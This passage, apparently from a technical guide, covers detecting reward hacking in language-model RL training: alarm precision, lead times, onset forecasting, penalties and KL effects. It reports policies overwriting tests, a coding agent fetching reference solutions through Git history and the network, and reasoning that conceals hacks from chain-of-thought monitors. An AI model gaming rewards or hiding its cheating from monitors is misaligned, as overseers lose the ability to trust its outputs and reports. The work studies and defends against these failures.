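A quarter of the runs in that archive hacked, which is far more than a team might see in practice. If the same alarm is applied to 1,000 new runs, of which 5% hack, it fires in time in 40 of the 50 hacked runs and raises false alarms in 380 of the 950 clean ones. Precision is then 40 / 420, or about 9.5%. It is lower than in the archive because hacking is rarer, even though the alarm's detection and false alarm rates haven't changed.

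The general formula is

precision = (recall × b) / [recall × b + f × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of runs that hack and f is the share of clean runs with a false alarm. Published experiments usually plant a loophole that most runs find, so their precision figures don't carry over to ordinary training. Recall and f carry over better, and a paper that gives both lets readers insert their own value of b.

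Recall and the false alarm rate are both uncertain in small archives. The 95% interval for a recall of 8 in 10 runs from 44% to 97%, and for 12 false alarms in 30 it runs from 23% to 59%. At a 5% base rate, precision could be from about 4%, using the worst ends of both intervals, to about 18%, using the best ends.

An alarm that stays silent in ten clean runs could still have a false alarm rate of up to 26% per run, at 95% confidence. If the rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in ten clean runs is (1 − f)¹⁰, which is still about 5% when f is 26%. If 5% of runs involve reward hacking, an alarm with 80% recall must have an f of about 4.2% or less to reach 50% precision. Showing this at the same confidence takes 70 clean runs with no false alarms. The 4-billion-parameter runs of Deng and colleagues averaged 49 GPU-hours each, so 70 such runs would take more than 3,400 GPU-hours.

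These bounds also assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same recipe with different seeds are not. Thirty independent clean runs without a false alarm would limit the true rate to about 10%. If the thirty runs came from three recipes with ten seeds each, and the correlation between seeds of a recipe were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 5.5 independent runs, and the limit would rise to about 42%.

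### Looking back only from failures

Practitioners usually learn which signals matter by checking the logs of a failed run for metrics that moved before the failure. In the 40-run archive, they would find an alarm that fired in time before 8 of the 10 hacks, but they would miss its false alarms in 12 of the 30 clean runs because they would have read only the logs of failed runs.

Watching several metrics makes chance warnings more likely. Suppose five panels unrelated to hacking each have a 20% chance of crossing their threshold at some point in any 100 steps. If they move independently, an engineer who accepts a warning from any panel would find one in the 100 steps before about 67% of failures (1 − 0.8⁵). Verma's claim, based on five panels, that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps ahead is close to what chance would produce under these assumptions. The claim may still be right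 for collapses, where a mechanism links entropy to the failure, but a count from failed runs can't establish it.

Lead time is most misleading for metrics that drift in one direction in almost every run, as entropy does, because an alarm on them will precede nearly every late hack, even if the drift is unrelated to the hack.

### The published lead times

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) reports the longest measured lead times, using rising autocorrelation in the hack rate as the warning sign. However, the result is based on only eight onsets, and computing the signal already requires hack labels. The table lists this claim with the others.

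| Source and signal | Claimed lead | Hacked or failed cases | Clean controls | Onset rule | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, five dashboard panels | 30–100 steps | "Most failed runs", no count | None | Reward visibly breaks | Not reported |
| Von Csefalvay, response length | Hundreds of steps | No data | None | None | Not reported |
| Wang's household-task alarm | 73, 53 and 13 steps | 3 | 11 | Collapse of task success | At most 1 of 11 runs |
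| Beigi and colleagues, PRIME score | About 40 steps | Averaged curves for one model | No per-run test | Hack rate of 25% at two evaluations | Not reported per run |
| Akter and colleagues, combined detectors | Median of 3 checkpoints, middle half 2–4 | 32 training conditions | No separate clean runs | Human win rate below 50% | 6.2% of answers, not runs |
| EleutherAI, trend in estimated exploit rate | At least 30 steps | 6 exploit types in one model | 10 cases, 8 from other models | Exploit rate above 10% | None at the best cut-off |
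| Wang and colleagues, log-reading agent | From 6 steps early to 82 late, in hindsight | 6 | None | CHERRL's joint rule | Not measured |
| Chauhan, autocorrelation | 700–2,800 steps | 8 | 12 curves | Not stated | 0 |

Only two rows in the table give false alarms on clean controls at an alarm threshold. Chauhan had no false alarms on 12 curves, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 22%, or higher if curves from the same training method are correlated. EleutherAI's perfect separation means that some cut-off would have made no errors, but EleutherAI did not fix one in advance.

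The lead in the PRIME row comes from curves averaged over runs, with a threshold that Beigi and colleagues call descriptive. Averaging hides the variation between runs that a user of the alarm would face. For example, three runs with leads of 100, 40 and −20 steps would also average 40, but the alarm would come too late in the third. After the researchers closed two of the three loopholes at about step 180, the policy's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose only 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

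Closing all three loopholes left the PRIME score at about twice its alarm threshold, as did switching to the complete tests. The score fell back to about 0.15 only under random rewards.

A long lead can be a false alarm. In the CHERRL comparison, Wang and colleagues also gave the logs to Claude Code, a general coding agent. Running Claude Haiku, it dated the self-praise hack on HealthBench to step 158, 302 steps before the reference onset, but it named the shortcut as growing length rather than self-praise. A backtest without a window would record this as a 302-step warning, the best in the group. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting early estimates as errors, just like late ones.

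### An alarm that reads only the step number

An alarm that rarely goes off falsely may still add nothing to what the engineer already knew. In the December 2025 version of Wong and colleagues' environment, the policy learned to overwrite the tests after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. An alarm set to go off at step 60 would have preceded every hack by about 20 to 40 steps without using any metric. Similarly, an alarm set for step 124 would have matched the PRIME score's 40-step lead on the averaged curves.

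A metric should be compared with a baseline that forecasts the onset of reward hacking from the step number and the recipe alone. For a recipe with past runs, the engineer can set the baseline to raise an alarm at an early percentile of the onset steps from other seeds. The metric is worth monitoring if it catches more hacks than the baseline at the same number of false alarms, or gives a longer lead time at the same recall.

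An engineer can also test directly whether a metric helps predict hacking beyond what the step number already predicts. If a run started hacking at step 120, the engineer compares its entropy at step 90 with the entropy at step 90 of other seeds of the same recipe that stayed clean until at least step 120. The engineer repeats this for every onset and calculates the share of comparisons in which the run about to hack had the lower entropy. A share near 50% means that entropy adds no predictive information to the step number. The test works only when seeds of one recipe hack at different times, or when some never hack.

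### Forecasting onset before a run

A clock can't forecast the onset of reward hacking for a new recipe because it needs past runs. SimHack, from Deng and colleagues, makes this forecast before anyone has run the recipe. Here a recipe means the starting policy, the choice and order of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt.

Deng and colleagues found that the starting policy's hack rate, the simplest basis for a forecast, does not determine when hacking takes over. One policy with a higher starting rate took longer to reach t50 than one that rarely hacked. The same starting policy also reached t50 at very different steps when they changed the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of rollouts.

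Sampling explains part of this, because a rare hack appears sooner when each batch has more rollouts. In the experiments, hacking started earlier with more rollouts per prompt. It also started earlier when easy prompts came first, possibly because the hard prompts were then grouped late in training, where few correct rollouts compete with the hacks.

SimHack does not train a language model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, estimated from the starting policy. It then repeats three operations:

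1. Pick the prompts that the recipe would use at this step.
2. Draw rollout outcomes for them at random from the stored probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for all prompts, giving each outcome a weight similar to its GRPO advantage.

The update works on offsets to the log odds. Leaving out a smoothing term, it is

new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. Through A, training strengthens or weakens a tendency that has already changed. Through b, a hack on one prompt can raise the odds of hacking on others. If a prompt starts with 20% correct, 1% hacks and 79% other outcomes, an offset of 2 for hacks multiplies their odds against "other" by 7.4 and raises their share to 6.9%. Deng and colleagues learn the values behind A and b from a few real runs, then simulate a new recipe 100 times to get a distribution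 of onsets.

Their full dataset has 325 runs over 33 recipes, with 75,399 training steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. They compared its forecasts with forecasts based on five real runs of each recipe, and scored both against five other real runs.

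| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th-percentile onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The forecasts of the median are impressive, but both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, the one with the lower learning rate. This is probably because its runs did not reach t50 and Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack's advantage remains. The rank correlation of 0.85 is less certain because it is based on eight recipes, and its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

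For a warning, the 20th percentile matters more than the median because it marks when the earliest fifth of runs will have hacked. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs on this measure, and worse on three of the eight recipes. The loss penalises late forecasts more heavily than early ones, scoring 0.08 for an onset forecast 10% too late and 0.02 for one 10% too early.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to select four prompt orders for training. Runs with these orders started hacking 96.6% later on average than runs with four standard orders, and solved slightly more problems honestly before then. Two of the standard orders put easy or hack-prone prompts first, so the improvement over a random order alone could be smaller.

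The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. That figure excludes the sampling needed to estimate the starting probabilities, which takes 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 prompts. The total is about a million rollouts, roughly the number that 20 runs of the larger model would generate. Forecasting also works only for loopholes that someone already knows how to detect, because every reference rollout needs a label.

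A SimHack forecast gives a distribution of hacking onsets for a training recipe, but it doesn't identify which seeds will hack early. If the median onset is step 150, some seeds may hack at step 100 and others at step 220. Training metrics could still help predict the onset in a particular run. A good test would start with SimHack's distribution and check whether entropy or length readings from the run in progress narrow it.

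The dataset could support part of this test. Deng and colleagues logged the text, label and reward of every rollout at each step, so other researchers could compute response length, reward curves and reward variance. Those researchers could also send the stored text to several judges to measure disagreement. KL divergence and policy entropy require the policy's token probabilities, which were not logged, so testing them would take saved checkpoints or new runs.

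Every run also had an open loophole. Runs that never reached t50 could serve as one kind of clean control, but measuring false alarm rates in environments without a known flaw would require more runs. As of October 2026, Deng and colleagues had only announced plans to release the data.

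## Setting thresholds and responding to an alarm

An alarm with a precision of 9.5% is wrong more than nine times in ten, but it can still be useful if responding to it takes little time. An engineer should act when

P(hack given the alarm) > cost of acting / loss avoided by acting

Suppose a missed hack loses 50 units of value. Reading some rollouts uses 1 unit, so it is worthwhile at any precision above 2%. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint uses 20 units, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. At 9.5% precision, the engineer should read rollouts but not roll back.

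The 2% figure is a lower limit, because reading saves nothing unless it finds the hack and someone removes it. If reading finds 80% of hacks and each discovery leads to a 20-unit rollback, the average saving per hacked run is 0.8 × (50 − 20), or 24 units, which raises the break-even precision for reading to about 4%. Less of the loss can be avoided when the alarm comes late. If half the damage is already done, a rollback saves 25 units, and its break-even precision is 80%.

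The same rule sets the alarm's threshold. Take 1,000 runs, of which 50 hack:

| Threshold | Hacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Precision of the added alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 60 | 25% | 25% |
| Medium | 40 | 380 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Loose | 45 | 700 | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The medium threshold is the best of the three. The loose threshold's overall precision of 6.0% looks acceptable, but only 1.5% of the 325 alarms it adds are correct, so they aren't worth checking. An alarm doesn't justify an automatic rollback, even at the strict threshold.

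The amount of training lost to a rollback varies a lot between teams. Wong and colleagues report 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, so discarding 50 steps of a 400-step run wastes 1 to 1.5 GPU-hours, which may be worth less than the time an engineer would spend reading. Anthropic lost three days of training when it rolled back Mythos Preview. A small team can therefore reasonably roll back on much weaker evidence than a large one.

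### Responses in order

The table uses the earlier figures of 3.8 minutes per training step and two minutes to read a rollout.

| Response | Steps that pass meanwhile | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read 20 high-reward rollouts | About 11 | Stored outputs |
| Run a held-out check | About 5 for a 20-minute check, almost 380 for a day-long one | A measure of true performance |
| Pause the run | None | A saved checkpoint |
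| Fix the grader | None while paused | A known exploit |
| Roll back | None while paused | A checkpoint from before the hack |
| Change the training settings | None while paused | Evidence that the new settings help |

To pause the run before reward hacking begins, an engineer who reads rollouts and then runs the 20-minute check needs about 16 steps of lead time. Once the run is paused, lead time no longer matters, but the hardware sits idle.

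**Reading rollouts** works best across several training steps. After examining how their log-reading agent succeeded and failed, Wang and colleagues advise human auditors not to look only at the latest high-scoring outputs. Comparing just the first and last outputs can reveal a hack, because it is often widespread in the last ones, but doesn't show when it began. To find the start, auditors can read outputs from the midpoint between a clean step and a hacked one, then repeat with the half in which the hack appeared. If outputs look clean at step 100 and hacked at step 200, four more readings narrow the start to a range of about six steps.

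The engineer should read the final outputs as well as the policy's reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on flawed rewards for three tasks. A monitor that saw the reasoning but not the output flagged only 18% of hacked rollouts on average. In one task, the policy reasoned about staying within a word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words.

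The held-out check prevents unnecessary rollbacks. Suppose reading raises suspicion about 32 of the 40 hacked runs behind the medium threshold's alarms and 19 of the 380 clean runs. About 63% of the 51 suspected runs are hacked, which is enough to justify a rollback. Checking all 51 first takes 102 units, at 2 units each. If the check clears 17 of the 19 clean runs, it saves 340 units by avoiding their rollbacks.

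Developers should fix the grader before rolling back, because an earlier checkpoint would otherwise train on the same flaw. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a coding agent that obtained reference solutions through four routes: the repository's Git history, command-line downloads, Python packages and Python's networking libraries. The developers hid the history and disabled Git commands, then blocked network access except to approved services. The network rule addressed three of the four routes, including variants that nobody had yet seen. Developers can quickly test any such fix by rescoring stored rollouts, since hacks should lose their reward and legitimate solutions should keep theirs.

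Deng and colleagues note that repairs can delay a run even after someone has found the hack. If only a few tasks share the flaw, removing them lets the run resume while the repair continues.

**Rolling back** to an earlier checkpoint removes what the policy has learned about the exploit. Fixing the flaw may not be enough to remove it, since hacking returned within 22 steps when Beigi and colleagues reintroduced their flawed tests. The checkpoint should come from before the first hacks found by reading the policy's outputs, which may be well before the alarm. When Tai and colleagues rolled back stalled runs, they restored the optimiser's state along with the policy's weights.

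**Changing the training settings** is the least certain response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends doubling the KL penalty after a rollback and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples, but this is practitioner advice rather than an experimental result.

There is better evidence for using easier training problems, which made hacking less common in Wong and colleagues' unmonitored coding runs. Policies trained on easier problems also solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems than policies trained on hard ones. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed their hack rates, so the easier data did more than delay hacking. Giving partial credit for each test passed did not delay hacking by a statistically significant amount.

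### Combining alarms

An engineer can require two alarms to fire before acting. Suppose each alarm fires in 80% of runs that hack and 40% of clean runs, and 5% of runs hack.

| Rule | Recall | Clean runs with a false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80% | 40% | 9.5% |
| Either of two independent alarms | 96% | 64% | 7.3% |
| Both, independent | 64% | 16% | 17.4% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 | 72% | 28% | 11.9% |
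| Both, always firing together | 80% | 40% | 9.5% |

Requiring two independent alarms nearly doubles precision, but it raises the share of missed hacks from 20% to 36% and shortens the warning. If one alarm fires 60 steps before the hack starts and the other fires 20 steps before, the rule gives only 20 steps of warning.

Requiring two alarms to fire together loses most of its gain in precision when the alarms share a cause, as sequence KL and response length do. A length alarm is better paired with an accuracy check under a fixed token budget, because legitimately longer reasoning can trigger the length alarm without failing the accuracy check. Engineers should measure how often two alarms fire together on clean runs before counting them as separate evidence.

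Given the costs above, it is usually better to start a reading when either alarm fires, but to roll back only after independent confirmation. Readings then get the higher recall of using both alarms, and only rollbacks, which are expensive, need high precision.

### Penalising or removing flagged rollouts

Software can also respond to individual rollouts, either by subtracting reward from each flagged rollout (a penalty) or by leaving flagged rollouts out of the policy update (screening). Wong and colleagues tested both on the run_tests() loophole, first with three seeds per setup in a December 2025 benchmark and then with ten in their 2026 paper.

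In the benchmark, a penalty based on perfect labels cut the hack rate after training from 79% to about 0%, and screening cut it to 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, none of the penalized runs hacked, but one of three screened runs did. With an AI judge, two of three screened runs hacked, and the penalty and screening both substantially reduced how much the policy learned.

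In the larger experiment, most runs still hacked under a simple penalty from a probe or a judge, and the policies solved far fewer problems than those trained without the loophole. Screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten seeds. It removed every full hack but kept correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, so training continued to reinforce the overwriting. If the true failure rate is 40%, three seeds would all stay clean about 22% of the time, so the benchmark could easily have missed the problem.

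The size of the penalty matters too. An undetected hack earns 3.5 in this environment, 0.5 of it for compiling. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and subtracts 3.0 from each, a hack earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

If the monitor also penalises 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt with probability s of success earns

0.5 + 3.0s − 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.2 + 3.0s

Hacking therefore has a higher expected reward on any problem the policy solves less than 20% of the time. At a 35% solve rate, honest attempts have an expected reward of 1.25 and are the better choice. This helps explain why easier problems reduce hacking, and why a monitor can work on average but fail on the hardest tasks.

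A larger penalty can cause a different failure, in which the model stops making a real attempt at the problem. This happened in 40% of runs when Wong and colleagues scaled the penalty with the probe's score and doubled its weight, but in only 12 of 670 runs overall.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other environments. In the medical one, the policy earns half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the biography one, extra weight on detail encourages the false padding described earlier. The improved monitors flagged more rollouts, and the researchers trained on easier prompts. They also switched to a stronger judge or, for the probe, from penalties to screening. The table shows the change in hack rate compared with unmonitored training.

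| Environment and monitor | Simple version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved medical monitors reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered medical performance by 1.2 points, but the judge did not. In the biography environment, the improved judge eliminated the hack, but the correctness score reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for a policy trained without the loophole. The conference abstract by Wong and colleagues summarizes these results too broadly when it describes hacking rates falling from 70–100% to 0%.

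The medical probe, which screens individual rollouts, shows how the acceptable false positive rate depends on the harm a false alarm does. At its original threshold, the probe caught 18% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of other answers. At the improved threshold, it caught 75% and wrongly flagged 48%. That false positive rate would be too high for an alarm that triggered rollbacks, but screening out one honest answer does very little harm.

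Training against a detector can weaken it, because the policy can earn more reward by producing hacks that the detector misses. A metric used as an alarm should therefore not be part of the reward. If a judge's score determines a penalty, the alarm should be based on something else, preferably hidden tests, since a second judge may have the same weaknesses. Likewise, a length penalty can keep the length curve flat while the policy exploits something else.

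### The side effects of a KL penalty

Raising the KL penalty is a common response to drift, but it may make hacks harder to find in the policy's reasoning. In preliminary experiments from 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute trained models on coding problems that they could solve less than 2% of the time. The prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the models not to use them, but they learned to cheat anyway.

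The researchers called reasoning unfaithful when it didn't match the output, for example when it described an honest attempt but the code cheated. Across three Olmo-32b seeds, reasoning was consistently less faithful with a KL penalty than without one. In a single Qwen-2.5-32b seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

They suggest that these hacks are simple enough to carry out without reasoning about them. The reward then depends only on the code, while the KL penalty pulls the written reasoning back towards the reference policy's honest-looking style. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss, but applying it only to the code roughly halved the unfaithfulness, which supports this explanation.

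The researchers don't know how often this happens in commercial training, where developers may use different penalties and filter out simple exploits. A KL penalty also isn't the only cause. The training update that Yan and Hewitt describe has no KL term, yet their models' reasoning revealed little about the hacks. They had a language model infer from sampled rollouts what the reward favoured, then added that description to the training prompts. This raised their two measures of how well a monitor could use the reasoning by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points.

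Rewarding faithful reasoning directly also worked in UK AISI's experiments, but it makes the detector's score part of the reward. Models that hacked with faithful reasoning scored about three times as high on tests of broader misalignment, so a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor is not necessarily safer.

An engineer who doubles the KL penalty has to measure the hack rate from the model's outputs, using the same hidden tests before and after the change. Seeing fewer suspicious passages in the reasoning isn't enough to conclude that hacking has fallen.
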